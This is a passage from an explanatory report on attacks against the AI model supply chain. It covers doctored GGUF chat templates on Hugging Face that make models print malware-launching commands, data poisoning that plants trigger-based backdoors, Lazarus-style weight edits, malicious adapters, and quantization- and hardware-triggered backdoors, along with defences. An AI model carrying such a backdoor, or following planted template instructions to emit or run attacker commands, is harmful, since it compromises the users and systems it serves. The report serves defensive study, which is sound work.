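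Mir2k uploaded the models on 22 and 24 November with clean templates. At that point nothing would have started ollie, and a review of the templates would have found nothing wrong. On 26 November, Mir2k replaced them with templates containing a hidden instruction for the model to begin every answer with a command. A user who copied and ran the command would have unpacked ollie from the model file and started it.

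The same account had also created 12 empty repositories named after models people expected soon, such as Qwen4-27B, possibly to attract the first downloads after a release. ThreatRoundup's *Poisoned AI Models on Hugging Face Hid a RAT* (2026) reports that neither account has a known connection to a tracked criminal group.

The timdedid models carried no malware, but their template added a fake system instruction to download and run a script when the user's message contained a very common phrase. An ordinary chat program can't follow that instruction, but an agent with access to the command line might. Düzgün could not recover the script, so nobody outside the group behind it knows what it would have done. The group used essentially the same attack that Fogel and colleagues had measured, but against real people.

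### What the numbers show

Düzgün's headline speaks of more than 2,400 victims. His own text corrects this, noting that Hugging Face counts downloads and not people.

The number of infected computers is unknown, and could be very small. KIberblick's *Trojaner in GGUF-Modellen auf Hugging Face* (2026) stresses that loading any of the five models ran no malware. The victim had to run the printed command, or give an agent permission to run commands and use a model that followed the instruction. Many of the downloads of Mir2k's models probably also came before the templates changed. The five models had 1,502 downloads at the time of the scan on 26 November, and at least 1,020 of those must have been of Mir2k's models. People who downloaded them before the change have the malware on their disks but not the instruction that would lead them to start it.

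The count kept rising after the report. *Five Malicious AI Models on Hugging Face Hid a Windows Trojan* (Faisal, 2026) cites an independent check that put it at 2,807 on 28 November. By then Hugging Face had disabled all five repositories for breaking its content policy, but disabling a repository does not remove copies from people's computers or other sites. On 29 November KIberblick found one of the timdedid files still available from Ollama, another service for downloading models, with 173 downloads. Its digital fingerprint matched the one in Düzgün's report.

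That match and Hugging Face's response are good evidence that the five models were malicious. The claim that there were only five depends on Düzgün's scan alone. If that count is right, about one in 45,000 GGUF repositories was malicious. *Canary*, a similar project, reports 24 malicious templates among 185,000 GGUF models, or roughly one in 7,700. The two projects may have counted different things, since Düzgün excluded research samples and tests. Both rates are low, but they don't account for popularity, and popular malicious models matter much more than obscure ones.

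The true number could also be higher than five. The scan did not read the weights, so it could not have found malware hidden in them, as in EvilModel, or a learned backdoor. It also covered only public repositories at one moment. If it had run a few days earlier, Mir2k's templates would have looked clean, although the extra bytes at the end of the files would still have been suspicious.

ThreatRoundup reports that antivirus and pickle scanners raised no alert on the live files. KIberblick points out that, according to Hugging Face's documentation, the platform's malware scan covers only files under 2 GB, which excludes most large models.

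### Checking templates and rebuilding files

A chat template is readable text, so anyone can inspect it before loading the model. The main warning sign is a condition that adds an instruction when the user's message contains particular words. Mir2k's template had an even simpler warning sign, an instruction that applied to every answer. Reading alone is not very reliable, however, because a backdoor can be easy to miss in a long template. Fogel and colleagues needed fewer than ten extra lines to create one, and some legitimate templates run to hundreds of lines.

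Comparing the template with the original developer's is better, because any added lines stand out. Fogel and colleagues released a tool for this, but they think the method is impractical on a large scale because many organisations change templates for good reasons, and each change would raise a false alarm. This is a serious problem for a hub with hundreds of thousands of repositories, but much less of one for someone who wants to run a single model. That person can discard the supplied template and use the developer's, which both Ollama and llama.cpp, a popular program for running GGUF models, allow.

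Hubs could instead search for the combination of features typical of a backdoor. Fogel and colleagues say this would have caught both of the doctored files in their agent demonstrations, though a careful attacker could disguise the pattern. Having people review every distinct template may be more thorough. Fogel and colleagues counted only 3,130 among the 1.8 million GGUF files on Hugging Face in April 2026. A hub could approve the good ones and flag any new template until someone had reviewed it. Reviewers would have to keep checking new variants, but not every upload.

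Extra bytes are easier to deal with than extra instructions because a program can detect them without judging what they mean. A GGUF header specifies where the weights end, so a program can reject any file that continues beyond that point. The safetensors loader already rejects files containing bytes that the header doesn't account for. If GGUF software did the same, it would not have opened Mir2k's files, even without a scanner that recognised ollie.

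A user can also rebuild the file, copying only the parts that belong there. Düzgün's free tool gguf-radar does this without changing the weights, and clears other spare areas where he hid data in laboratory tests. The tool became public only on 27 November, and KIberblick, which had not tested it, advises people to read its code and run it in isolation. The rebuilt file will no longer match the publisher's fingerprint, so any check against that fingerprint has to be done before rebuilding.

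These checks apply to only one version of a model, and Mir2k's late change is a good reason to repeat them before accepting an update. Users should also be suspicious of any command that a model prints unprompted. Limits on what an agent may do would reduce the damage if a bad template passed the checks.

Neither gguf-radar nor Wood and Stringer's reordering would remove a backdoor the model has learned, since both are meant to leave its answers unchanged.

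## Backdoors learned from poisoned training data

An attacker who cannot access a developer's servers may still be able to poison its training data, because much of that data comes from public web pages. If enough poisoned documents get in, the developer's own training process creates the backdoor. Nobody has tampered with the weight file after training, so the developer's signature on it would be valid and checking it would not reveal the backdoor.

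### How a model learns a rule for a rare condition

A language model learns by predicting the next token, a word or part of a word, in its training text. Each weight update makes the tokens that actually came next slightly more likely in that context. Everything the model learns this way depends on context, so it learns to continue a French page in French and a recipe with cooking steps. It can also learn a fact about a small town from a handful of pages.

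A backdoor is another pattern of this kind. If the same behaviour follows the trigger in every poisoned document, linking the two improves the model's predictions. Ordinary documents contain no counterexamples, because the trigger does not appear in them. The model still learns from them how to write when the trigger is absent, so the unwanted behaviour appears only with the trigger.

A backdoor may rely mostly on abilities the model already has. *LLM Forensics* (Antoun, Kulumba and colleagues, 2026) studies Gaperon, a family of English-French models whose developers deliberately added harmless triggers for switching to French or German. The triggers worked up to 99% of the time. Earlier analyses summarised in the paper found that the triggers redirect parts of the model that already handle language. In the version with 8 billion weights, early layers combine the words of the French trigger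 into one signal, middle layers pass it along, and the last layer turns it into a preference for French words. The model could already write French, so the poisoned text only had to teach it when to switch.

Ordinary test scores barely change, mainly because the test questions do not contain the trigger. The poisoned documents are also too small a share of the data to do much general damage. In *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026) measured this general damage by training models with different shares of corrupted text and recording the increase in perplexity, a measure of how poorly a model predicts a text. The increase roughly followed Δ ≈ Cεᵃ, where Δ is the relative increase in perplexity on clean text, ε is the poisoned share, and C and a depend on the size of the model and how long it has trained.

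The exponent a can be expected to be 2 because training brings a model close to a minimum of its error, where the error rises with the square of the distance the weights move. A small poisoned share ε moves the weights by a distance proportional to ε, so a share a thousand times smaller would do a million times less damage.

The exponents in the actual training runs were not whole numbers, and Halder and colleagues prove that smooth conditions like these cannot normally produce such exponents. They suggest that rare, extreme examples in the data are responsible. In their simplified model, q describes how quickly examples become rarer as they get more extreme. The exponent is q/(q + 2) if the amount of data stays in proportion to the size of the model, and 2 − 2/q if there is far more data. With q = 3, making the poisoned share a thousand times smaller would reduce the damage by a factor of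 about 63 in the first case and 10,000 in the second.

Halder and colleagues did not test backdoors, and they poisoned a larger share of the data than a typical attacker would, so the formula is only a rough guide to what happens at very small shares. *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (Hu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) provides more convincing evidence by directly comparing backdoored models with 4 billion weights to a clean model of the same design. The backdoored models averaged 58.5% on five standard tests, and the clean model averaged 58.3%.

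### The 250-document result

In October 2025 Souly and colleagues, from the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic and three other institutions, reported that the success of a poisoning attack depends much more on the number of poisoned documents than on their percentage of the pretraining data. Researchers had previously assumed that an attacker had to control a fixed percentage, such as 0.1%. This made large models look fairly safe, since 0.1% of 260 billion tokens is 260 million tokens, or about 155,000 documents of the length used in the experiment below.

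The researchers trained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion weights from scratch. The standard amount of training data was about 20 tokens per weight, a ratio that earlier research had found to use computing power efficiently. This meant 12 billion tokens for the smallest model and 260 billion for the largest. The researchers also trained the two smaller sizes on half and double the standard amount. They mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into each training set at random positions and trained every combination three times, for a total of 72 models.

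The backdoor made a model produce gibberish after the trigger. Souly and colleagues chose this behaviour partly because they could measure it straight after pretraining, whereas many other backdoors show up only after fine-tuning. They gave each model 300 test passages, with and without the trigger, and compared the perplexity of its output. When perplexity rose by more than 50, the text was noticeably garbled.

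The backdoor worked at every model size with 250 poisoned documents, raising perplexity by more than 200, but it did not work with 100. The models learned it at similar points in their training, when they had seen about the same number of poisoned documents but very different amounts of clean text.

The poisoned documents averaged 1,680 tokens, so 250 of them contained 420,000 tokens, or 0.00016% of the largest model's 260 billion training tokens. The same documents made up 0.0035% of the smallest model's standard training set, a share more than 20 times larger, yet the backdoor worked about equally well in both models.

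Souly and colleagues offer a plausible explanation. A larger model is trained on more clean text, which might dilute the poisoned documents, but it also needs fewer examples to learn something. The two effects seem to roughly cancel out. If that continues to hold, collecting more web text does not protect a developer. It may make an attack easier, because attackers have more places to plant the same 250 documents.

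### Larger models and more complex behaviour

The backdoor in the experiment made models produce gibberish, which is about the simplest thing a backdoor could do. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) accepts that the result makes poisoning more plausible, but notes that it does not show 250 documents could teach a leading model to steal data. The largest model tested was also far smaller than the leading ones. Poisoning with 250 documents may still work for a model trained on 10 trillion tokens, where the poison would be one token in 24 million, but that is far beyond what the experiment tested.

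The training data of Apertus, a family of openly released models, includes 50 poisoned conversations, repeated twice, that were meant to make the models answer in German after a trigger. In early tests by Antoun and colleagues, the released models did not respond to the trigger reliably. This observation is small, but it fits the finding that 100 documents were too few.

Souly and colleagues also left open whether backdoors from pretraining survive the later steps that turn a model into an assistant. Hu and colleagues tested this with a more dangerous backdoor, meant to make the finished model run a command chosen by the attacker. They trained models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion weights from scratch on 100 billion tokens, 0.1% of them poisoned. They then used only clean data to turn the models into agents that operate a computer by typing commands. The steps were fine-tuning on examples, training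 on human preferences, and reinforcement learning, in which the model practises tasks and is rewarded for succeeding.

The researchers tested two kinds of trigger and gave each agent 32 attempts at every test request. The table shows how often at least one of the 32 attempts contained the attacker's command.

| Weights in the model | More effective trigger | Less effective trigger |
|---|---|---|
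| 0.6 billion | 13.1% | 2.1% |
| 1.7 billion | 51.9% | 4.0% |
| 4 billion | 92.7% | 10.5% |

The chance of success in a single attempt is lower than these figures. Hu and colleagues count 32 attempts because an agent in real use may encounter the trigger many times, and the attacker needs to succeed only once. Without the trigger, the poisoned agents produced the command in at most 0.06% of attempts, and clean models never produced it.

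Clean training does not reliably remove a backdoor. This agrees with earlier findings by Anthropic, cited by Microsoft, that several kinds of safety training failed to remove one. Souly and colleagues found that further clean training weakened their language-switching backdoor, but slowly, and at a speed that varied with how the poisoned data had been mixed in.

Hu and colleagues used far more poison than Souly and colleagues did. They equate 2,500 documents with a 0.0005% share, so the 0.1% in their main experiment was about 500,000 documents. When they cut the poison to 2,500 documents, the 4-billion-weight agent produced the command for only 1.4% of requests, again counting 32 attempts at each. Those documents held about 500,000 tokens, slightly more than the 420,000 that reliably produced gibberish in the earlier experiment.

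This is weak evidence that complex behaviour needs much more poisoned data than simple behaviour. It comes from a single training run with the less effective trigger, and a run with 20 times as much poisoned data did even worse, at 0.8%, so chance clearly has a large effect on such small numbers. It is still a good reason not to quote "250 documents" as the amount needed for every backdoor in every model.

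The success rate rose with model size for both triggers, and Hu and colleagues expect leading models to be at least as vulnerable. But in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026) found that fine-tuning on clean data removed more of the poison's effect from their largest model than from their smallest. They trained models with 65 million to 1.3 billion weights on text that favoured one company over a rival, such as Boeing over Airbus. With 0.1% poison, the largest model preferred the favoured company 19.0 percentage points more often than a clean model did, but only 2.6 points more often after fine-tuning. In the smallest model, the difference fell from 18.6 points to 7.4.

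The results probably differ because Graf and colleagues' poison had no trigger. Fine-tuning changes how a model answers questions in general, so it can weaken a general preference without targeting it. It has much less effect on a response to a trigger that never appears in the fine-tuning data. If this is right, fine-tuning may remove propaganda more easily from larger models but backdoors less easily. Both experiments used models too small to show whether this happens.

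Hostile text has already reached a source of real training data. The Pravda network, a group of pro-Kremlin websites, has published millions of pieces of propaganda with the help of AI tools. DFRLab's *Pravda in the pipeline* (2026) reports that the network's content is in Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages that many developers train on. It also reports signs that language models had absorbed some of it. DFRLab thinks the network almost certainly intends to influence the answers of particular models. This is poisoning in the broad sense, but it is not evidence of a backdoor.

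### Post-training and coding agents

Post-training covers all the training after pretraining, and companies that never pretrain a model often do some of it themselves. *Trained to betray* (Minnich, Eliahu and colleagues, 2026), a study Microsoft published on 12 November 2026, examines the risks at this stage for coding agents, which write and run software. It describes how both poisoned datasets and poisoned checkpoints can lead to an attacker's code running on a user's machine, and to other malicious activity.

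A company that fine-tunes someone else's model needs to know where both the model and the new data came from. It can inspect the new data before training, but a backdoor already in the model's weights is harder to find, and the company may never see the data that put it there. Reviewing the fine-tuning examples does little to address such a backdoor, because it may remain even after fine-tuning on clean data.

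Outsiders have more difficulty poisoning post-training data than web pages, since developers usually select this data more carefully and keep it private. But if an attacker does get in, adding clean data does little to weaken the attack, as in pretraining. Souly and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B and OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo on data that taught them to comply with harmful requests when a trigger was present. Increasing the clean data for Llama from 1,000 examples to 100,000 made little difference to the attack. Without the trigger, Llama still refused harmful requests, and its scores on standard tests were about the same as after clean fine-tuning.

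### Filtering the training data

Developers already discard most of the web text they collect, because much of it is spam, duplicated or badly written. Graf and colleagues estimated how much poisoned text would survive this filtering if an attacker posted it in comment sections. They inserted comments into saved copies of pages from Common Crawl, rather than live websites, and ran the pages through the published filters for Dolma 3, the training data for the open model Olmo 3.

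Graf and colleagues found comment sections on 3.4% of 181,857 pages. Of the comments they inserted there, 71.9% survived the extraction of plain text from the page. Of the pages that still contained the comment, 5.5% passed all the filters. Multiplying these rates gives about 0.13%, so an attacker would have to try roughly 190,000 pages to get 250 poisoned documents into the final dataset. Graf and colleagues consider this feasible with automated posting. It may be harder than they suggest, because saved copies of pages do not show all the protections that websites have against automated comments.

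The filters removed 94.5% of the pages that reached them, but they also removed 92.8% of pages with ordinary comments, so the high rate is not evidence that they recognised poison. They judge the language and quality of a whole page, so a hostile comment below a well-written article can pass with it. The filters still help by raising the number of pages an attacker has to reach. Some routes also fail for unrelated reasons. For example, poison in automated advertisements would hardly ever reach the training data, because the extracted page omits the advertisement's text.

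Some developers use a language model to rewrite web pages before training. In Graf and colleagues' tests, this removed gibberish and repeated instructions but preserved about two thirds of false claims. Rewriting could therefore be a good defence against the attack that needed only 250 documents, but it would do less against poison written in natural language. It also doesn't protect any data that the developer leaves unrewritten.

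A filter for poisoned documents would have to be extremely accurate. If an attacker placed 10,000 documents and the filter caught 97% of them, 300 would remain, which is more than the number that worked in the gibberish experiment. Hu and colleagues think filters will struggle for this reason, and because poisoned documents can read like ordinary text. Souly and colleagues add that researchers have taught models to respond to prompts that never appeared in the training data, so a search of the data for the trigger might find nothing.

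### Records of sources and control of access

A record of data sources lists where each document came from, when the developer collected it and how it was processed. The record is useful mainly after someone finds a problem, because it does not reveal whether a document is poisoned. The developer can then use it to identify other documents from the same source and the models trained on them. This matters a great deal for pretraining data, since Graf and colleagues warn that repairing the damage may require retraining a model from scratch.

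Cryptographic hashes, short fingerprints calculated from a file's contents, let people check part of the record. Some datasets are lists of web addresses, and the person who downloads a page may get something different from what the dataset's maintainers saw. If the maintainers publish a hash for each item, downloaders can detect any later change. But a page that was already poisoned when the maintainers first saved it will still match its hash.

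Timing causes a similar problem with sites that anyone can edit. Wikipedia's editors may quickly undo a malicious change, but a copy saved in the meantime will still contain it. Souly and colleagues cite an estimate that an attacker could manipulate up to 6.5% of Wikipedia's tokens, which would affect about 0.27% of Dolma, an earlier version of the open dataset. Saving copies at unpredictable times, or accepting only edits that have stood for a while, makes this attack harder.

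Graf and colleagues propose using source records to decide what gets into the dataset. A developer could give less weight to pages where strangers can post without an account, filter comments separately from the main article, or compare copies of a page from different dates to see what users have added. The main weakness of their test was that it treated each page as a single piece of text, which these proposals avoid. Graf and colleagues do not report how much poison these methods would stop or how much useful text they would lose.

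Controlled access means limiting who can add to or change a training set and logging what they do. For important datasets, a developer can require a second person to approve each change, then check that the approved version's hash matches that of the version used in training. Banerjee, writing for the compute policy team at the think tank IAPS, argues that someone with access to training data can insert poisoned examples that leave no obvious trace in the finished model. This argument supports limiting access but doesn't measure how well the limits work.

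The experiments on the number of poisoned documents support the argument indirectly. If a few hundred examples can be enough to plant a backdoor, one dishonest employee or contractor could supply them, and the rest of the team could not make up for it by adding more clean data. Access controls should be most useful for fine-tuning examples and preference data, which a developer can keep private, and less useful for text collected from the web, where anyone can publish.

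### Tests after each training step

Developers already save checkpoints during training and can run the same tests on each one. If a model starts refusing less often or writing worse code between two checkpoints, the developer can narrow the investigation to the data it trained on in that interval, which testing only the finished model would not allow.

Hu and colleagues' results show why testing must continue after pretraining. With the more effective trigger, their largest model rarely produced the attacker's command straight after pretraining, because it had not yet learned the format of agent requests. After the first round of fine-tuning, the attack's success rate was 92.0%. A developer who tested for the backdoor only before fine-tuning could have concluded that the model was clean. If the backdoor then appeared, the developer would probably have looked for the cause in the fine-tuning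 data, which contained no poison.

Even well-timed tests can miss a backdoor. Hu and colleagues could measure theirs after every step because they had planted it themselves, but a real developer would not know the trigger. Ordinary tests are good at finding general damage and changes that affect everyday answers, but they would not have exposed this attack at any step. To find a backdoor, a developer would have to guess the trigger by luck or use a scanner that can search for unknown triggers.

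## Backdoors placed directly in weights or adapters

Poisoning training data is an uncertain way to plant a backdoor, because the attacker has to get documents past the filters and the model may not learn the intended behaviour from them. An attacker who can write to a stored model avoids both problems by changing the weights directly. The training data stays clean, so even a perfect review of it would not reveal the backdoor.

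### Who can change a stored model

The attacker has to edit or replace the weights at some point between training and use. Microsoft says an attacker could do this by compromising an account, a development pipeline or a storage system (Pogorelec, 2026, *Microsoft researchers demonstrate hidden backdoor technique for AI agents*). The account might belong to an employee who publishes a company's models. A pipeline is the series of automated steps that trains, converts and releases a model, and an attacker who controls one step can alter every version that passes through it. A storage system holds the checkpoints between these steps. An employee with the right permissions could change the weights without breaking into any of these.

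Attacking through a public hub is even easier, because the attacker can download a well-known model, alter it and upload the result under a trusted-looking name. The repository that imitated an OpenAI model in May 2026 spread ordinary malware this way, and an altered model could spread just as well.

Companies that train their own models therefore face the problem too, according to Microsoft's researchers, quoted in *Microsoft says small tweaks to model weights could create AI ‘sleeper agents’* (Kobie, 2026). A digital signature exposes changes made after signing, but if an insider alters the weights before that, the company will sign the altered version.

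### Microsoft's Lazarus study

In 2023, the company Mithril Security demonstrated direct editing by changing an open model to state one particular falsehood and uploading it to Hugging Face. The edited model did as well as the original on standard tests. *Lazare, veni foras* (2026), by Zeng, Severi and colleagues at Microsoft, describes this demonstration and investigates how small a change would be enough to control an agent.

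Lazarus, a method published in November 2026, plants a backdoor in an AI agent's model using fewer than ten neurons, the small processing units in a network. It is called Lazarus because the neurons it uses are normally almost inactive. The altered model works as usual until a trigger appears in the user's request or in text that the agent reads while working. The model then writes a command chosen by the attacker, which the agent's software may run.

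The researchers tested NVIDIA's Nemotron-Terminal-8B, Alibaba's Qwen3.6-27B and Google's Gemma-4-31B-IT, all openly published models. In most tests, the command was harmless and printed a marker. The backdoor required changing seven neurons in Nemotron, out of more than 12,000 in a single layer, and six in Qwen.

With only 23 example sessions, the researchers got Nemotron to produce the command in at least 98.8% of the test sessions that contained the trigger. Qwen was harder, reaching 51.0% with 23 examples and 83.7% with 2,393. The Hacker News' *Microsoft Researchers Show AI Agents Can Be Backdoored* (2026) gives a range of 51% to 99.5% across all the Qwen and Gemma setups. Even 51% would be useful to an attacker, because the model has to produce the command only once. After that, the damage depends on the agent's permissions.

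Most of these figures come from recorded sessions, in which the researchers gave the model a record of an agent's work and checked whether it would predict the command at the right place. When Nemotron generated text freely instead, it produced the command in about 99% of triggered sessions, according to The Hacker News, so the recorded sessions do not seem to have overstated how often that model produces it. For an attack to succeed, the agent's software must also accept the command and the victim's network must not block it.

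The Hacker News also describes a live demonstration in which a researcher asked an agent running Nemotron, this time with ten edited neurons, to repair a web server. The agent worked normally for three turns. Then the server returned a connection error, and the agent downloaded and ran a script from another computer. The script had full control of the isolated test environment but only printed a banner.

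### Effects on ordinary use

In the recorded sessions without a trigger, about 2,100 for each type of trigger, the altered Nemotron never produced the command. This favors the attacker, but a true rate as high as one in 700 could still produce no cases in a sample of that size. One of the free-writing tests did find a rate of 0.14%, or about one in 700. An agent that someone uses all day might therefore eventually produce the command without a trigger and expose the backdoor, but a few hundred test questions would probably not reveal it.

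Zeng and colleagues also compared the original Qwen with two altered versions on two years of problems from AIME, an American mathematics competition, and on Terminal-Bench, a set of tasks for agents that type commands. None of the problems or tasks contained the trigger.

| Test | Original model | Altered, trigger in the request | Altered, trigger met during the work |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2025 | 61.7% | 57.5% | 60.4% |
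| AIME 2026 | 65.8% | 65.4% | 65.8% |
| Terminal-Bench 2.1 | 46.6% | 42.0% | 42.0% |

The Terminal-Bench difference is only four tasks (37 completed instead of 41, out of 88), with one attempt at each, so chance could easily have produced it. Still, five of the six scores for the altered versions are lower than the original's and none is higher, so the edits may have made the model slightly less capable, which a user who had only the altered model would have no way to notice.

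The attacker also has to know something about the victim's software, because agent programs expect a model to write commands in different forms and ignore anything in the wrong form. One altered Qwen, meant to work with several programs, produced the complete command in the right form in 75% of triggered sessions for one program, 26% for another, and 40% for a program whose format had not been among its training examples. A stranger who uploads a model for anyone to download would probably do worse than an insider who knows which software the victim uses.

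However, the attack takes less skill than one might expect. Claude Code, an AI agent running Anthropic's Opus 4.5, discovered the central idea in February 2026, and the researchers spent the following months testing it and developing defences. The method also needs far less computing power than training a model.

The Hacker News and Pogorelec both report that Microsoft has not seen attackers use the technique, but few people have looked. The large scan of Hugging Face in November 2026, for example, did not cover the weights. Lazarus edits do leave traces in the weights, and a detector built for the study found 91.4% of the altered test models, with a false positive rate of 9.7%.

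In October 2026, Pillar Security (2026) announced BadEngram, an attack that also changes only a small part of a model. It plants a lasting backdoor by altering only the memory component, a store of learned values that the rest of the network looks up as it runs. Some new models, including versions of Qwen and DeepSeek, have this component. Pillar Security and its partner Fujitsu say that ordinary testing is unlikely to find the backdoor. The claim comes from a security company's press release, but it is consistent with what Zeng and colleagues measured.

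### Adapters and unofficial versions

Lazarus is an attack on a complete model, but many people who want a new ability add an adapter to a model they already have. A common kind, the LoRA, is small because it stores a change to a table of weights as two much thinner tables, which the software multiplies together. For example, a table of 4,096 by 4,096 contains about 16.8 million weights, while two thin tables of 4,096 by 16 together contain 131,072 numbers, less than 1% as many.

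Adapters are cheap to produce and easy to share, and hubs host many from people the user has never heard of. Verifying the original model does not reveal a backdoor in an adapter.

In *The Model That Fixes Your Code Might Hack the Linux Kernel*, Mada backdoored five open models of different designs, using a single adapter for each. The backdoors inserted malicious code into particular software projects, but the models otherwise behaved normally. Mada thinks the same techniques would work on virtually any model. Five is a small sample, but the variety of designs makes this plausible.

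Harmful changes are hard to recognise in an adapter because adapters are meant to change a model's behaviour. A user has no obvious standard for how differently a model should answer with a medical adapter, for example, whereas any difference between a file that claims to be an official release and the developer's copy is suspicious. CrowdStrike's *Supply Chain Risk from Backdoored LoRA Models* (2026) describes a scanner intended to find backdoored adapters before anyone uses them.

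People often merge an adapter into the model by adding its changes to the original weights and saving the result as one ordinary weight file. The next user sees only that file, with no separate adapter to check.

The most popular unofficial versions of models may be "abliterated" ones, which no longer refuse requests. The security company ProjectDiscovery, quoted in *Backdooring Open-Weight AI Models* (Schneier, 2026), calls them the most common reason people download modified weights without checking them. It notes that abliterated versions exist of most popular open models, including Qwen, Llama and OpenAI's gpt-oss. The official developers do not supply such versions, so anyone who wants one has to trust a stranger or make it themselves. Safety tests are of little use here, because the uploader already advertises that the model complies with harmful requests, and the tests cannot show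 whether it also contains a backdoor.

There is no good estimate of how many backdoored adapters are in circulation. The sources report demonstrations, which don't show that most adapters or unofficial models are malicious. The argument for caution is that an attacker could easily hide a backdoor in one.

### Models that change when someone compresses them

Careful testing can miss problems in a model if the version in use differs from the one tested. The most common reason they differ is quantization, which compresses the original and, strictly speaking, produces a different model.

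*Mind the Gap* (Egashira, Staab and colleagues, 2025) showed that an attacker can prepare a model that appears harmless at full precision but misbehaves once quantized. Earlier researchers had done this for simple quantization methods, and the paper extended the attack to the more complicated methods used for GGUF files. In tests on three language models and nine GGUF quantization types, the difference between the full-precision and quantized versions was 88.7 percentage points for writing insecure code, 85.0 for inserting content the attacker wanted and 30.1 for refusing harmless requests.

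A volunteer who compresses the prepared model with standard software and shares the result in good faith can switch on the bad behaviour without knowing it, even after testing the original at full precision. Trusting the volunteer therefore does not protect the user. Checking the original file against the developer's published hash does not help either if the developer is the attacker.

Other routine steps can have the same effect. *FloatDoor* (Loose, Mächtle and colleagues, 2026) cites published attacks in which the unwanted behaviour appears only after the user fine-tunes the model, or after a compiler reorganises the model's calculations to make them faster.

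### Identical weights on different hardware

Even an identical file can behave differently on two machines. Computers store most numbers with limited precision and round after each calculation, so the order of a sum can affect its result. Suppose a computer kept only three significant digits and had to add 1,000, 4 and 4. If it starts with 1,000 + 4, it rounds 1,004 to 1,000, and adding the other 4 gives 1,000 again. If it adds the two 4s first, it gets 1,008, which rounds to 1,010.

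Chips with different designs add numbers in different orders, which can slightly change the result. In *Hardware-Triggered Backdoors*, Möller, Imgrund and colleagues (2026) describe a calculation whose exact answer was 1, but which gave about 0.99999994 on an NVIDIA A100 and 0.99999905 on an NVIDIA H100. They found that an attacker can make differences of this size matter, though they almost never do otherwise.

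The researchers tested three image recognition models on five NVIDIA setups. For each pair of setups, they picked a random image and altered the model until it classified that image differently on the two. This succeeded more than 90% of the time for almost every combination, and the altered models kept a median of 99.8% of their original performance. Calculating with more digits, which earlier researchers had suggested as a remedy, did not prevent the attack. In some models, the backdoor distinguished an ordinary A100 from one divided into several virtual processors.

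However, the attack affected only images that the attacker had chosen in advance, and it became ineffective when the researchers tried to include five. Möller and colleagues also report positive results for some defences.

Loose and colleagues then showed a similar result for a language model, without needing particular inputs. They used two adapters to alter Qwen3-4B so that the platform it ran on acted as the trigger. The platforms they studied included chips from NVIDIA, Google, Amazon and Alibaba. Given identical requests, the altered model was about three times as likely to write code with exploitable flaws on the chosen platform as on the others. Its scores on two standard tests were about the same on all platforms. An attacker would need to know which model and platform the victim uses and have access to the same kind of platform, but much of this hardware can be rented.

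CertiK's *Weight2Shell*, published on 25 November 2026, demonstrates a backdoor that depends on the hardware running the model. Researchers at CertiK, a security company, connected OpenAI's coding agent Codex to an altered model and typed an ordinary greeting. The agent opened the computer's calculator when the model ran on a Mac, but only replied politely when it ran on an A100 GPU. The weight files on the two machines had matching hashes, and the model contained no instruction to check which machine it was on. The machines handle some extremely small numbers differently, and the researchers had trained the model so that this difference determined whether it produced a reply or a command.

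CertiK's demonstration shows that, contrary to a common assumption, a model can pass inspection on one computer and behave differently on another that has the same file. The weights were identical on both machines, so comparing hashes would not have revealed the problem. The demonstration involved only one pair of machines, and the model did something harmless, which was to open a calculator.

### Testing the version that will run

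The remedy for these differences is to test the model in the form and on the hardware that people will use, as CertiK also advises. For a compressed model, that means testing the compressed file with any adapters in place and the same software settings. The hardware has to match closely, because dividing up an A100 made a difference in some of Möller and colleagues' models.

Many organisations instead try a model on a small, cheap machine and then run it on a powerful server. Möller and colleagues assume their attacker would exploit this arrangement. A customer who pays for access to a model on someone else's servers may not know what hardware it runs on. In that case, the customer should at least run the tests through the same service as the real requests and repeat them from time to time, since the provider may change the hardware or the compression.

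Such tests would work quite well against some of these attacks. Loose and colleagues' altered model wrote more insecure code in response to ordinary requests, so a good set of programming tasks should reveal the problem on the affected platform. Comparing the results with those from the same tasks on a different platform would make it clearer. Egashira and colleagues' compressed models should be even easier to catch because they misbehaved so often.

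Testing on the right machine helps much less when a backdoor, such as a Lazarus edit, has an ordinary trigger, because the tester still has to guess that trigger. Möller and colleagues' backdoors are similarly hard to find because they appear only with the chosen images.

### Errors in memory while a model runs

All the attacks described so far change a model before it starts running. An attacker may also be able to corrupt the copy of the weights that a computer loads into memory, while the file on disk remains correct. A hash check at loading time would not detect the change.

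In July 2025, researchers at the University of Toronto demonstrated an attack called GPUHammer. It exploits a known weakness of memory chips, in which very frequent access to one row of memory can disturb neighbouring rows and flip a stored bit from 0 to 1 or the reverse. They flipped bits in the memory of an NVIDIA RTX A6000, a professional graphics card. A single flipped bit reduced the accuracy of an image recognition model from about 80% to 0.1%.

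One bit can do this, even though networks can tolerate the replacement of a fifth of their contents with malware, because it can cause a much larger error in a single weight. Hidden malware changes each weight slightly, but flipping one bit in the part of a 16-bit weight that records its scale can multiply the weight by 65,536. A weight of 0.01 then becomes about 655, and that one value can overwhelm everything the later layers calculate.

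GPUHammer damages a model but does not give it a backdoor. The attacker must also run a program on the same graphics card as the victim, which is possible when a cloud provider shares cards between customers but not when one organisation has the card to itself. The attack failed to flip any bits on an A100.

NVIDIA responded by advising customers to turn on error correction, which stores extra bits so that the card can detect and repair a single flipped bit. On the A6000, this slows some machine learning work by up to 10% and uses 6.25% of the memory, which seems worthwhile on a shared card. Reloading the model from a verified file also removes the damage, because the attack doesn't change the stored copy.

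## What infrastructure security covers and where it stops

Error correction on a graphics card is an ordinary hardware setting that also protects models. Many standard security measures do too, and a company that neglects them has little chance of keeping its models intact. But these measures mostly control who can reach a machine and what programs can do on it, and some attacks on models need neither an intruder nor a malicious program. A backdoor that a model has learned will still work when an authorised employee opens an approved file with up-to-date software that does its calculations correctly.

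### Six ordinary controls and five kinds of attack

The table compares six common controls with the main ways of attacking a model. "Prevents" means the control blocks the attack, "limits" means it makes the attack harder or less damaging, and "misses" means it makes little difference. Hidden payloads are malware stored among the weights or in unused parts of the file.

| Control | Code that runs at loading | Hidden payloads | Doctored templates | Poisoned data | Altered weights |
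|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Access control | Limits: guards a company's own files, but not a stranger's upload | Limits: guards a company's own files, but not a stranger's upload | Limits: guards a company's own templates, but not a repackaged model | Limits: guards private data, but anyone can publish on the web | Limits: stops outsiders, but not a dishonest employee or a previous owner |
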